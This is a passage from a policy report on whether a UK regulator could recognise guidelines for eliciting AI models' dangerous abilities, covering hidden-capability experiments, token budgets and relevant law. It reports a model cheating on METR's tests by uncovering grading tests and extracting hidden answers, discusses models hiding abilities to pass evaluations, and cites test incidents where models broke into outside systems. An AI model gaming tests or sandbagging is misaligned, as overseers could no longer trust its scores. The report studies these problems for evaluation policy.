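| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 25.4 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

*Percentage of correct answers after each type of elicitation*

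An evaluator who always put five examples in the prompt would have done best on both password-locked models but scored 27 per cent, instead of 61, on one of the circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning was weak on the password-locked models, although Greenblatt and colleagues had found it very effective on their own password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues' own technique, which adjusts selected parts of the network, beat both kinds of fine-tuning on three of the four models.

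The contrast was even sharper when the researchers instructed ordinary models to underperform. Including five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on a test of general knowledge from 27 to 73 per cent, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24 to 16 per cent.

These results support the AI Security Institute checklist's advice to try every promising technique, and count against any guideline that prescribes one technique for all models. They also suggest a rule that when evaluators have correct answers, they should train the model on a few of them before trusting a low score.

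### Do larger budgets always help?

McFadyen and colleagues give good evidence that a test with a small token budget can miss an ability. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models they looked at were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models tended to gain more from a large budget, so tests with a fixed limit may understate the ability of each generation by more than the last.

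Their scoring is generous because they counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. This suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a password works, better than medical advice, where a patient may not know which of several answers to believe. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

More tokens can also lower a model's accuracy. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four models budgets of 64 to 4,096 tokens and found that accuracy fell at some larger budgets on 3 to 19 per cent of questions. The models' ranking also changed with the budget. These budgets are much smaller than those in the hacking exercises, so the result may not carry over to long tasks.

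The effect also differs from model to model. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, required a model to succeed on all three attempts at a task. It reports that more reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32 to 56 per cent, whereas GPT-5.4's score stayed within four points at every setting.

A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have done better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit the token limit in about 81 per cent of its failed runs on a set of hacking tasks, but it may have been wasting tokens. An evaluator can check for waste by reading the transcripts, as METR recommends, or by raising the limit and rerunning the tasks.

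### Three answers for one model

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

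| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

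A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the engineering, so counting the run as a success overstates that skill. But the model might have been able to do the work without cheating, in which case counting the run as a failure understates the skill. If the evaluator is worried about hacking, the theft is itself evidence of a dangerous ability. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful teams could get different amounts of cheating even if they score it the same way.

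METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

When accident estimates are this uncertain, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering. Evaluators have less to rely on, because a model contains nothing as well understood as a valve. They can at least publish the result under every reasonable treatment, as METR did.

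The guidelines only partly meet HSE's condition on effectiveness. Researchers have shown that some techniques recover abilities that other researchers had hidden, and that testing with a small budget can give misleading results. But these experiments test separate techniques, not a whole guideline. METR called its 2024 evaluation protocol, which incorporates its elicitation guidelines, its "current best guess".

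### Scope

HSE wants good practice to define when it is relevant, and most of the texts state their limits clearly. METR designed its guidelines for models that act on their own, but thinks substantial parts would also suit other dangers.

Each text meets the condition on its own, but together they leave a gap. The most detailed advice on agents is still METR's first draft, and agents cause many of the difficulties that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed. Evaluators can also infer too much from a low score. The AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a guideline should require evaluators to say which kinds they tested.

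Another difficulty is that HSE supports codes mainly for things firms use repeatedly, such as standard components, while each new AI model is different from the last. But much of the testing is repetitive, including setting questions aside, repairing broken runs and recording settings, and a code could reasonably cover that work.

### Clear specification

Elicitation guidelines are precise about setting questions aside, but not about when an evaluator has tried enough prompts. HSE's advice on engineered stone was similarly uneven, clear about water but vague about silica. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and the craft is difficult to write down as a legal minimum.

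McFadyen and colleagues offer a way to make one part of the craft more exact. They recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets, and they measure how fast a score is still rising when the test stops. If *y*(*T*) is the score at the maximum budget *T*, and *y*(*T*/2) is the score at half of it, the rate is

*g* = (*y*(*T*) − *y*(*T*/2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

This gives the number of percentage points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. The researchers describe growth as weak if *g* is below 1. For example, if a model scores 40 per cent with 5 million tokens and 42 per cent with 10 million, *g* is about 6.6, so the evaluator has stopped too early to find the model's limit.

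A regulator could turn this into a stopping rule, although McFadyen and colleagues use it only to describe their results. The rule would need many runs. In a test with 500 runs, two successes in the second half of the budget would push *g* above 1. With the study's 12 FrontierMath problems, run five times each, one such success would be enough. The rule also covers only tokens, so a model could pass it and still improve sharply with a better scaffold.

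The guidelines therefore meet this condition for how to design and report a test, but not for how much elicitation is enough. That question matters most to a developer whose model is just below a threshold.

### Who has agreed?

HSE looks for a consensus among the people with a stake, but consultation on the elicitation guidelines has mostly been among their writers and other specialists. Even STREAM's 23 advisers were all experts. CAISI, however, did invite public comments on its draft.

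The people exposed to the risk are much less well represented in this process. If a model can attack computer networks, they include hospitals, water companies and small businesses that may never have heard of elicitation. They could still say how much harm an attack would do to them and how long they would need to prepare for one, which would help the writers decide how much testing is worth paying for. UK AISI wants shared practices across "the AI safety, security, and broader capabilities communities", but even this leaves out most of the possible victims.

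This condition is not met, but the standard should not be set too high. On the fuel-storage group, regulators stood in for the people living near the depots, and the members of the international network could claim to do the same. But the fuel regulators had the power to impose changes on the industry, while the network's guide is only advice.

### How quickly do the guidelines age?

Some parts of the guidelines go out of date within months. Evaluators first gave models about 100,000 tokens for a FrontierMath problem, and later 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues then found that increasing the budget to 10 million still raised the score. Evaluators following a guideline that fixed the budget at either earlier level would have stopped too soon.

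Elicitation techniques can also become outdated. Evaluators have often given a model several separate attempts at a task, but McFadyen and colleagues found that this helps newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse when the researchers divided the budget between ten attempts than when they used it all on one.

Task collections can fail too. In 2024, METR thought its collection was fairly unlikely to become too easy too soon, because some tasks took experienced people a week. METR could still put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, between 75 minutes and just under six hours, with a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, the range was 5 to 40 hours, even with METR's usual method.

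Other advice should last much longer, because evaluators will still need to keep the final questions separate, read the transcripts and report what they tried, whatever the next model can do. A regulator could put these principles in a stable text and keep the budgets, tools and techniques in a dated annex.

The annex would need a rule for when to revise it. British law has a similar rule in regulation 3, which requires an employer to review a risk assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or if the work has changed significantly. The AI Security Institute lists events that could justify retesting a model, such as a new tool, access to fine-tuning or the discovery of a better elicitation method. The same events could trigger a review of the annex. A review could also be triggered if a second team greatly improved on a score, or if the scores of a set of models were still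 rising at the recommended budget.

A review trigger works only if someone is responsible for acting on it. METR's first draft was still in use after more than two years, and HSE took two years to prepare its sheet on engineered stone. By comparison, Anthropic released three generations of its largest Claude model (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) in the nine months to February 2026.

An expiry date would be safer than a trigger alone. If the annex lapsed after, say, six months unless its writers renewed it, a developer could not rely on an old budget just because nobody had updated it. The 1972 noise code had no expiry date, and the average employer could rely on it for more than 15 years. An expiry date would not help with a technique discovered the week after a renewal, so the developer would still have to keep up with new methods, as the law expects of employers where knowledge is developing.

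### A floor or a shield?

The guidelines fall short of several of HSE's conditions, but a regulator might still want to recognise them early. Without a minimum standard, a developer can test its model for an afternoon with one simple prompt and report that it found nothing dangerous. The experiments with hidden abilities show how misleading such a report could be. Requiring evaluators to try several techniques, hold back some questions and train the model on a few correct answers where they have them would prevent the worst mistakes. The regulator would not need to settle what counts as a perfect test to require this.

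Early recognition would also help employees who want to do the work properly, because they could point to a minimum when a manager wanted to shorten the tests to meet a launch date. And because good practice applies regardless of a firm's own risk estimate, being sure its model was harmless would not excuse a developer from the tests.

A weak minimum could protect the developer instead of the public. A company could follow the guideline, stop testing at the recommended budget and tell a court that it had done what the authorities asked, as employers successfully did with the 90-decibel code. A company that tested harder and found something alarming might even be worse off, as Courtaulds and Pretty Polly were.

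Grenfell is the more worrying comparison, because panels that burned fiercely on a real wall could pass a small-scale test. A model that refuses dangerous requests or hides what it can do could similarly pass a poor evaluation. The AI Security Institute thinks the science is too new for evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and says it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to find the most that a determined attacker could get from a model.

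Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different parts of the guidelines. Minimum requirements for evaluators have the best evidence, and they give a developer little protection if the regulator makes clear that meeting them may not be enough. The protection comes from rules that let a developer stop at a set point, such as after a fixed budget or a month's work, and those rules have the weakest evidence.

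---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I again left out the page with METR's elicitation guidelines (S10), because I have not seen the confirmation I asked for after the last section. The "reasoned guesses" statement you wanted appears only on that page. In its place I used METR's description of its 2024 protocol as its "current best guess", from its resources page (S11). If you confirm S10, the exact statement can go in at the end of "Three answers for one model".*

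## Who could recognise them, and with what legal effect?

HSE recognises a practice as good because following it satisfies a legal duty, so it could recognise elicitation guidelines only if a duty it enforces applies to AI. The 1974 Act does not mention AI, but its general duties are not limited to named hazards, and two of them might be broad enough to apply to an AI developer.

### Risks to people outside the company

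Section 3 requires every employer to conduct its undertaking (its business) so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. HSE breaks this into three conditions: there is an employer or a self-employed person, somebody else faces a risk, and the risk arises from the conduct of the undertaking.

A company that trains AI models is an employer, and testing and selling models is part of its business. The argument for applying section 3 is strongest when the company's own tests go wrong. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, a combination of OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached its production database. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude also broke into other organisations' systems. In tests like these, the developer chooses the model,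 the task and the computer. HSE considers control over the place and conditions of work very important, though not always decisive. If such a test put a hospital's computers at risk, a prosecutor would not have to wait for a patient to be hurt, because "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger.

Elicitation can itself create this kind of risk, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards and give it powerful tools. Rules for containing a model during those tests would fit HSE's definition of good practice more easily than rules for measuring its abilities, because containment controls a risk directly.

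Misuse after release is harder to bring within section 3. If a stranger uses a model to attack a water company, the developer can argue that the risk came from the criminal's conduct and that it had no control over him. A prosecutor could reply that the developer decided to release the model and chose its safeguards, and that section 3 concerns exposing people to risk, not who finally causes the harm. The section's wording allows both arguments.

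Section 3 also covers only health and safety. Many hackers want to steal money or data, which falls outside it unless somebody could be injured or made ill. Helping someone make a biological weapon is much closer to the harm the Act was meant to prevent.

Geography is another obstacle. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and some American developers have offices there, so inspectors could inspect part of the work, but they might not be able to reach the people who decide to release a model.

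Even where section 3 applies, HSE decides how much effort to put into enforcing it. It gives priority to major hazards and construction, and less to areas such as consumer safety that have other regulators. When two authorities could act, HSE compares their powers and their knowledge of the risk. That comparison is awkward for frontier AI, the most capable models, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) knows the risks but has no enforcement powers. HSE has inspectors who can issue prohibition notices, but most of its published work on AI concerns workplaces.

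### Is a model an "article for use at work"?

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* looks more promising because it deals with testing. Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must make it safe for people at work to use, so far as is reasonably practicable. They must also do any testing this requires, or arrange for someone else to do it.

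Designers and manufacturers have a further duty to do "any necessary research" to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" limit only the duty to eliminate or minimise risks, so a designer who never looked for a danger could not defend itself simply by saying that looking was expensive. It could still argue about how much research was "necessary".

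If this duty applied to AI models, elicitation guidelines would be a natural benchmark for it. They would qualify as a code in form, because *General interpretation of Part I*, the Act's list of definitions, counts any documentary form of practical guidance as a "code of practice". HSE could then approve a set of them as an ACOP.

It is unclear whether software counts as an "article". An article for use at work is "plant" designed for people to use or operate at work, or something designed as a component of such plant. Plant "includes" machinery, equipment and appliances. That list is open-ended, so a court could decide that software is equipment. But section 6 refers to people cleaning, maintaining and dismantling articles, which suggests that Parliament had physical objects in mind.

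Consumer law has the same problem. The legal briefing *Changing Digital Landscape 2* (2022) found it unclear whether "product" in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 includes software. After both laws were made, Parliament gave consumers rights over digital content by creating a separate category instead of extending the definition of "goods". A developer could argue that the separate category would have been unnecessary if ordinary words for physical things already covered software.

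Software inside a machine is an easier case. If a model steers a warehouse robot, the robot's manufacturer has to make sure the whole machine is safe. But that duty may not extend to the developer of a general-purpose model, who did not design it as a component of that robot. HSE also applies section 6 only where no more specific product safety law applies, so section 6 has a smaller role for new machinery.

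The rest of section 6 was not written for software either. "Supply" means sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase. A developer that charges customers to send questions to a model on its servers may not be doing any of these, and nobody sells or hires out a model whose weights are free to download. Designing an article is enough to create a duty, so this gap matters most for companies that pass on somebody else's model.

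Importers have a heavier responsibility because they can be answerable for what a foreign designer did. If downloading a model counted as importing it, a British company could be responsible for tests that an American developer had failed to run. But Section 6 lets a company rely on other people's tests where this is reasonable. Elicitation guidelines would help, since a company could reasonably trust a low score more if the developer had followed them.

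Even if a court accepted that a model is an article, the duty concerns safety while a person at work is using it. That might include an office worker whose AI agent damages a hospital's network, but it would not include a criminal working from his bedroom, who is the sort of person many elicitation tests are about.

### What HSE regulates now

HSE claims narrower powers than a bold reading of the Act might give it. It regulates the use of AI where it affects health and safety in the workplaces it covers, and in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and other products. It expects employers to assess the risks of using AI, including cyber security threats, and to control them so far as is reasonably practicable. In the minutes of its January board meeting, HSE (2026) likewise places responsibility on duty-holders for managing the risks that AI poses in their workplaces.

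HSE wants benchmarks and is helping to write international standards. It hopes that as benchmarks develop, firms will manage AI like any other risk. It plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. AISI has supported research into the use of AI at major-hazard sites.

This could give elicitation guidelines an indirect legal role. Suppose a chemical company wants an AI agent to adjust the temperature of a reactor. The company must assess what could go wrong, including whether the agent could bypass the limits on its access to other equipment. It probably cannot find this out alone, because it lacks both the staff and the access to the model. HSE could accept a developer's report as adequate evidence on that point if the developer had followed recognised guidelines.

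The chemical company would then have a reason to ask for such a report, and the developer would have a commercial reason to provide it. The legal duty would remain with the chemical company, so a developer that refused would not break the law, though it would lose a customer. A developer that sold mainly to the public might not care about losing that customer.

### An institute without powers and a law without a benchmark

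AISI can test models and publish guidelines, but it cannot make anybody follow them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that AISI is "not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. Britain also has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

In its November 2026 report, the committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain models, verify safety claims independently or stop a release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the requirements. The government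 does not have to adopt these recommendations.

A narrower measure is further advanced. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to understand how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and secondary legislation and a consultation will follow.

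Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes, and when an MP asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, if an essential service such as an energy company depended on them. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Each has a reason to stress a different part of the clause. Smith worries about delays to new models, while Miller's company monitors AI agents and he wants the law to do more.

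The government might soon need a standard for adequate tests if Smith's reading is right, but if Miller's is right, it would mainly learn about inadequate tests afterwards. Neither Smith nor Miller mentions any rule on how thoroughly a developer must elicit its model's abilities.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has gone a little further in principle. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that he wants developers to disclose risks, report incidents promptly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

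### The European Union's code and standards

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act leaves the details to separate codes of practice and technical standards.

Independent experts led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. The EU's AI Office organised the work, and about a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The European Commission and a board of member states then assessed the code as adequate.

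The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, to reduce the risk that evaluators miss an ability or that the model deceives them. These techniques include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and changes to the computing power available during a test. The evaluators must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and reproduce the conditions in which customers are likely to use it.

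Matching the attacker is a better target than a fixed budget because it rises as attackers improve. But it is harder to check, because a developer and a regulator could agree about every test the developer ran and still disagree about what a well-funded criminal group could do.

Following the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but only until a harmonised standard is available. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a standard takes legal effect once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Unlike the code, a harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat a developer that meets the standard as meeting the duties it covers unless somebody shows otherwise.

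A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it had to rely on this alternative. HSE treats firms that depart from good practice similarly, but it asks whether their alternative controls the risk equally well, while the Commission asks whether it fulfils the Act's obligations.

### California and Illinois

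California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires much less. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any document or a body to decide whether a consensus exists. A developer could choose METR's guidelines, the international network's or an industry group's.

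The choice matters because a developer must comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for a violation. It creates no presumption that the developer's tests are adequate. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because promising only to "consider leading practices" carries very little risk compared with promising to spend a month on elicitation, although customers and journalists can at least see how vague a promise is.

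HSE would not accept California's phrase as a definition of good practice, because HSE has to judge a practice for itself.

Early versions of another Californian bill, SB 813, offered a much larger reward. In the 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had some protection against claims for injury or property damage. Each body would have proposed its own plan for keeping risks acceptable. If developers could choose between certifiers, the most lenient would have a commercial advantage, so the attorney general's checks would have had to be strong enough to offset it.

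The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report auditors' misconduct to it. This would help to remove bad auditors, but it would not specify how much elicitation is enough.

Illinois SB 315 also relies on audits. An auditor can use the developer's own framework to check whether the developer kept its commitments, but would need an outside benchmark to judge whether those commitments were adequate.

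| Text | Who writes it | Who approves it | What following it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ACOP | HSE or another body | HSE, with the Secretary of State's consent | HSE treats the firm as doing enough on the matters covered |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with many participants | The Commission and member states assess it | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |
| EU harmonised standard | European standards bodies | The Commission, by publishing a reference | Presumption of conformity |
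| Practices under SB 53 | Any standards body or industry group | Nobody | No presumption, but the developer must keep to its own framework |
| Certifier's plan under SB 813 (2025 version) | A private certifier | The attorney general | Some protection in claims for injury or damage |

### What recognition on HSE's model would need

Another British regulator could use HSE's method to recognise elicitation guidelines. For that recognition to have legal effect, Parliament would first have to create a duty that developers could meet by following the guidelines, such as a duty to make a suitable and sufficient assessment of a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it.

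The regulator would also need the power to obtain models, logs and transcripts, because a published score alone does not show how carefully the test was run. The committee's plan to separate the regulator from AISI would help, because AISI wrote one of the leading sets of guidelines and a different body should decide whether those guidelines are strict enough.

A new law could set stricter consultation requirements than section 16 and name groups that the regulator must consult, such as hospitals and water companies.

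The recognised text would have to state which models and dangers it covers, and when developers must follow it. A requirement that applied only at release would miss earlier risks. Several of the incidents in 2026 happened during testing, and a developer may let thousands of its own staff and agents use a model for months before any customer sees it. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development as well, so the text might require a shorter assessment before internal use and a full one before release.

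Developers should be free to use a different method if it works at least as well. This is easier to prove for elicitation than for most safety measures. Evaluators can run both methods on the same models and compare the scores, whereas a chemical company can't cause explosions at its plants to compare two relief valves. Suppose, for illustration, that the recognised method averages 52 per cent on ten models with hidden abilities and a developer's own method averages 55. The developer would have a good case, unless its method did much worse on one or two of the models.

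The procedure for changing an ACOP is too slow for token budgets and scaffolds, so these would need to be revised separately from the stable principles. The principles could have the status of an ACOP, while the budgets and scaffolds could go in a dated annex, issued as ordinary guidance that the regulator can change by itself. A developer that ignored the annex would still face unfavourable evidence in court, but an outdated budget would not reverse the burden of proof.

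### Who should write the benchmark?

Only developers know how they trained their models, which kinds of fine-tuning damage them and what the models' unedited reasoning looks like. They also have far more practice than any outsider at getting good work out of their own models. A guideline written without them would probably omit the best elicitation techniques and require some that don't work.

They also have much to gain from a lenient benchmark. A low limit on testing saves them time and money before a launch, and a low score can justify cheaper safeguards. The largest developers might favour an expensive benchmark if smaller rivals could not afford it. The Society for Computers & Law reports that companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that the companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

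The fuel industry had a similar conflict of interest after Buncefield, but its regulators could impose changes and had their own engineers, who could tell when a company exaggerated a difficulty. During the drafting of the EU's code, the developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which some campaigners considered privileged access. The meetings were probably necessary, but publishing what each company asked for, and which requests the chairs accepted, would have let outsiders judge how much influence the companies had.

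Independent evaluators are the obvious choice to balance developers' influence, but they depend on developers for access, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that helps to write the benchmark and hopes to test future models has a reason to avoid proposals that developers would hate. METR's demanding rules on budgets and missing evidence suggest that it did not give in to this pressure. Still, a benchmark with legal force would give everyone involved more to gain or lose.

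Even a government institute can lose access to the models it tests. In September 2026, AISI disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* gives the date).

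With a legal right of access, evaluators would not have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. The usual objection is that developers would respond by keeping their models out of Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK, compared with 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7 per cent. The four-point gap gives a rough idea of how many more releases might be delayed or withheld under stricter rules, but the EU's other digital laws could account for some or all of it.

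Access rights would not solve the problem with Washington. Parliament can make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the American government could still forbid an American developer to share it. The British regulator would then have to choose between blocking the model and accepting tests that it could not repeat.

---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: the pages supplied cover only Britain. I wrote the passages on the EU AI Act, its code and SB 53 from general knowledge and have not checked them against the current texts or for changes since October 2026. For SB 813 and AB 1405 I could describe only the 2025 versions, not the September 2026 ones, and for Illinois SB 315 I had only your mention of its audits. All of these need checking against the laws before publication.*
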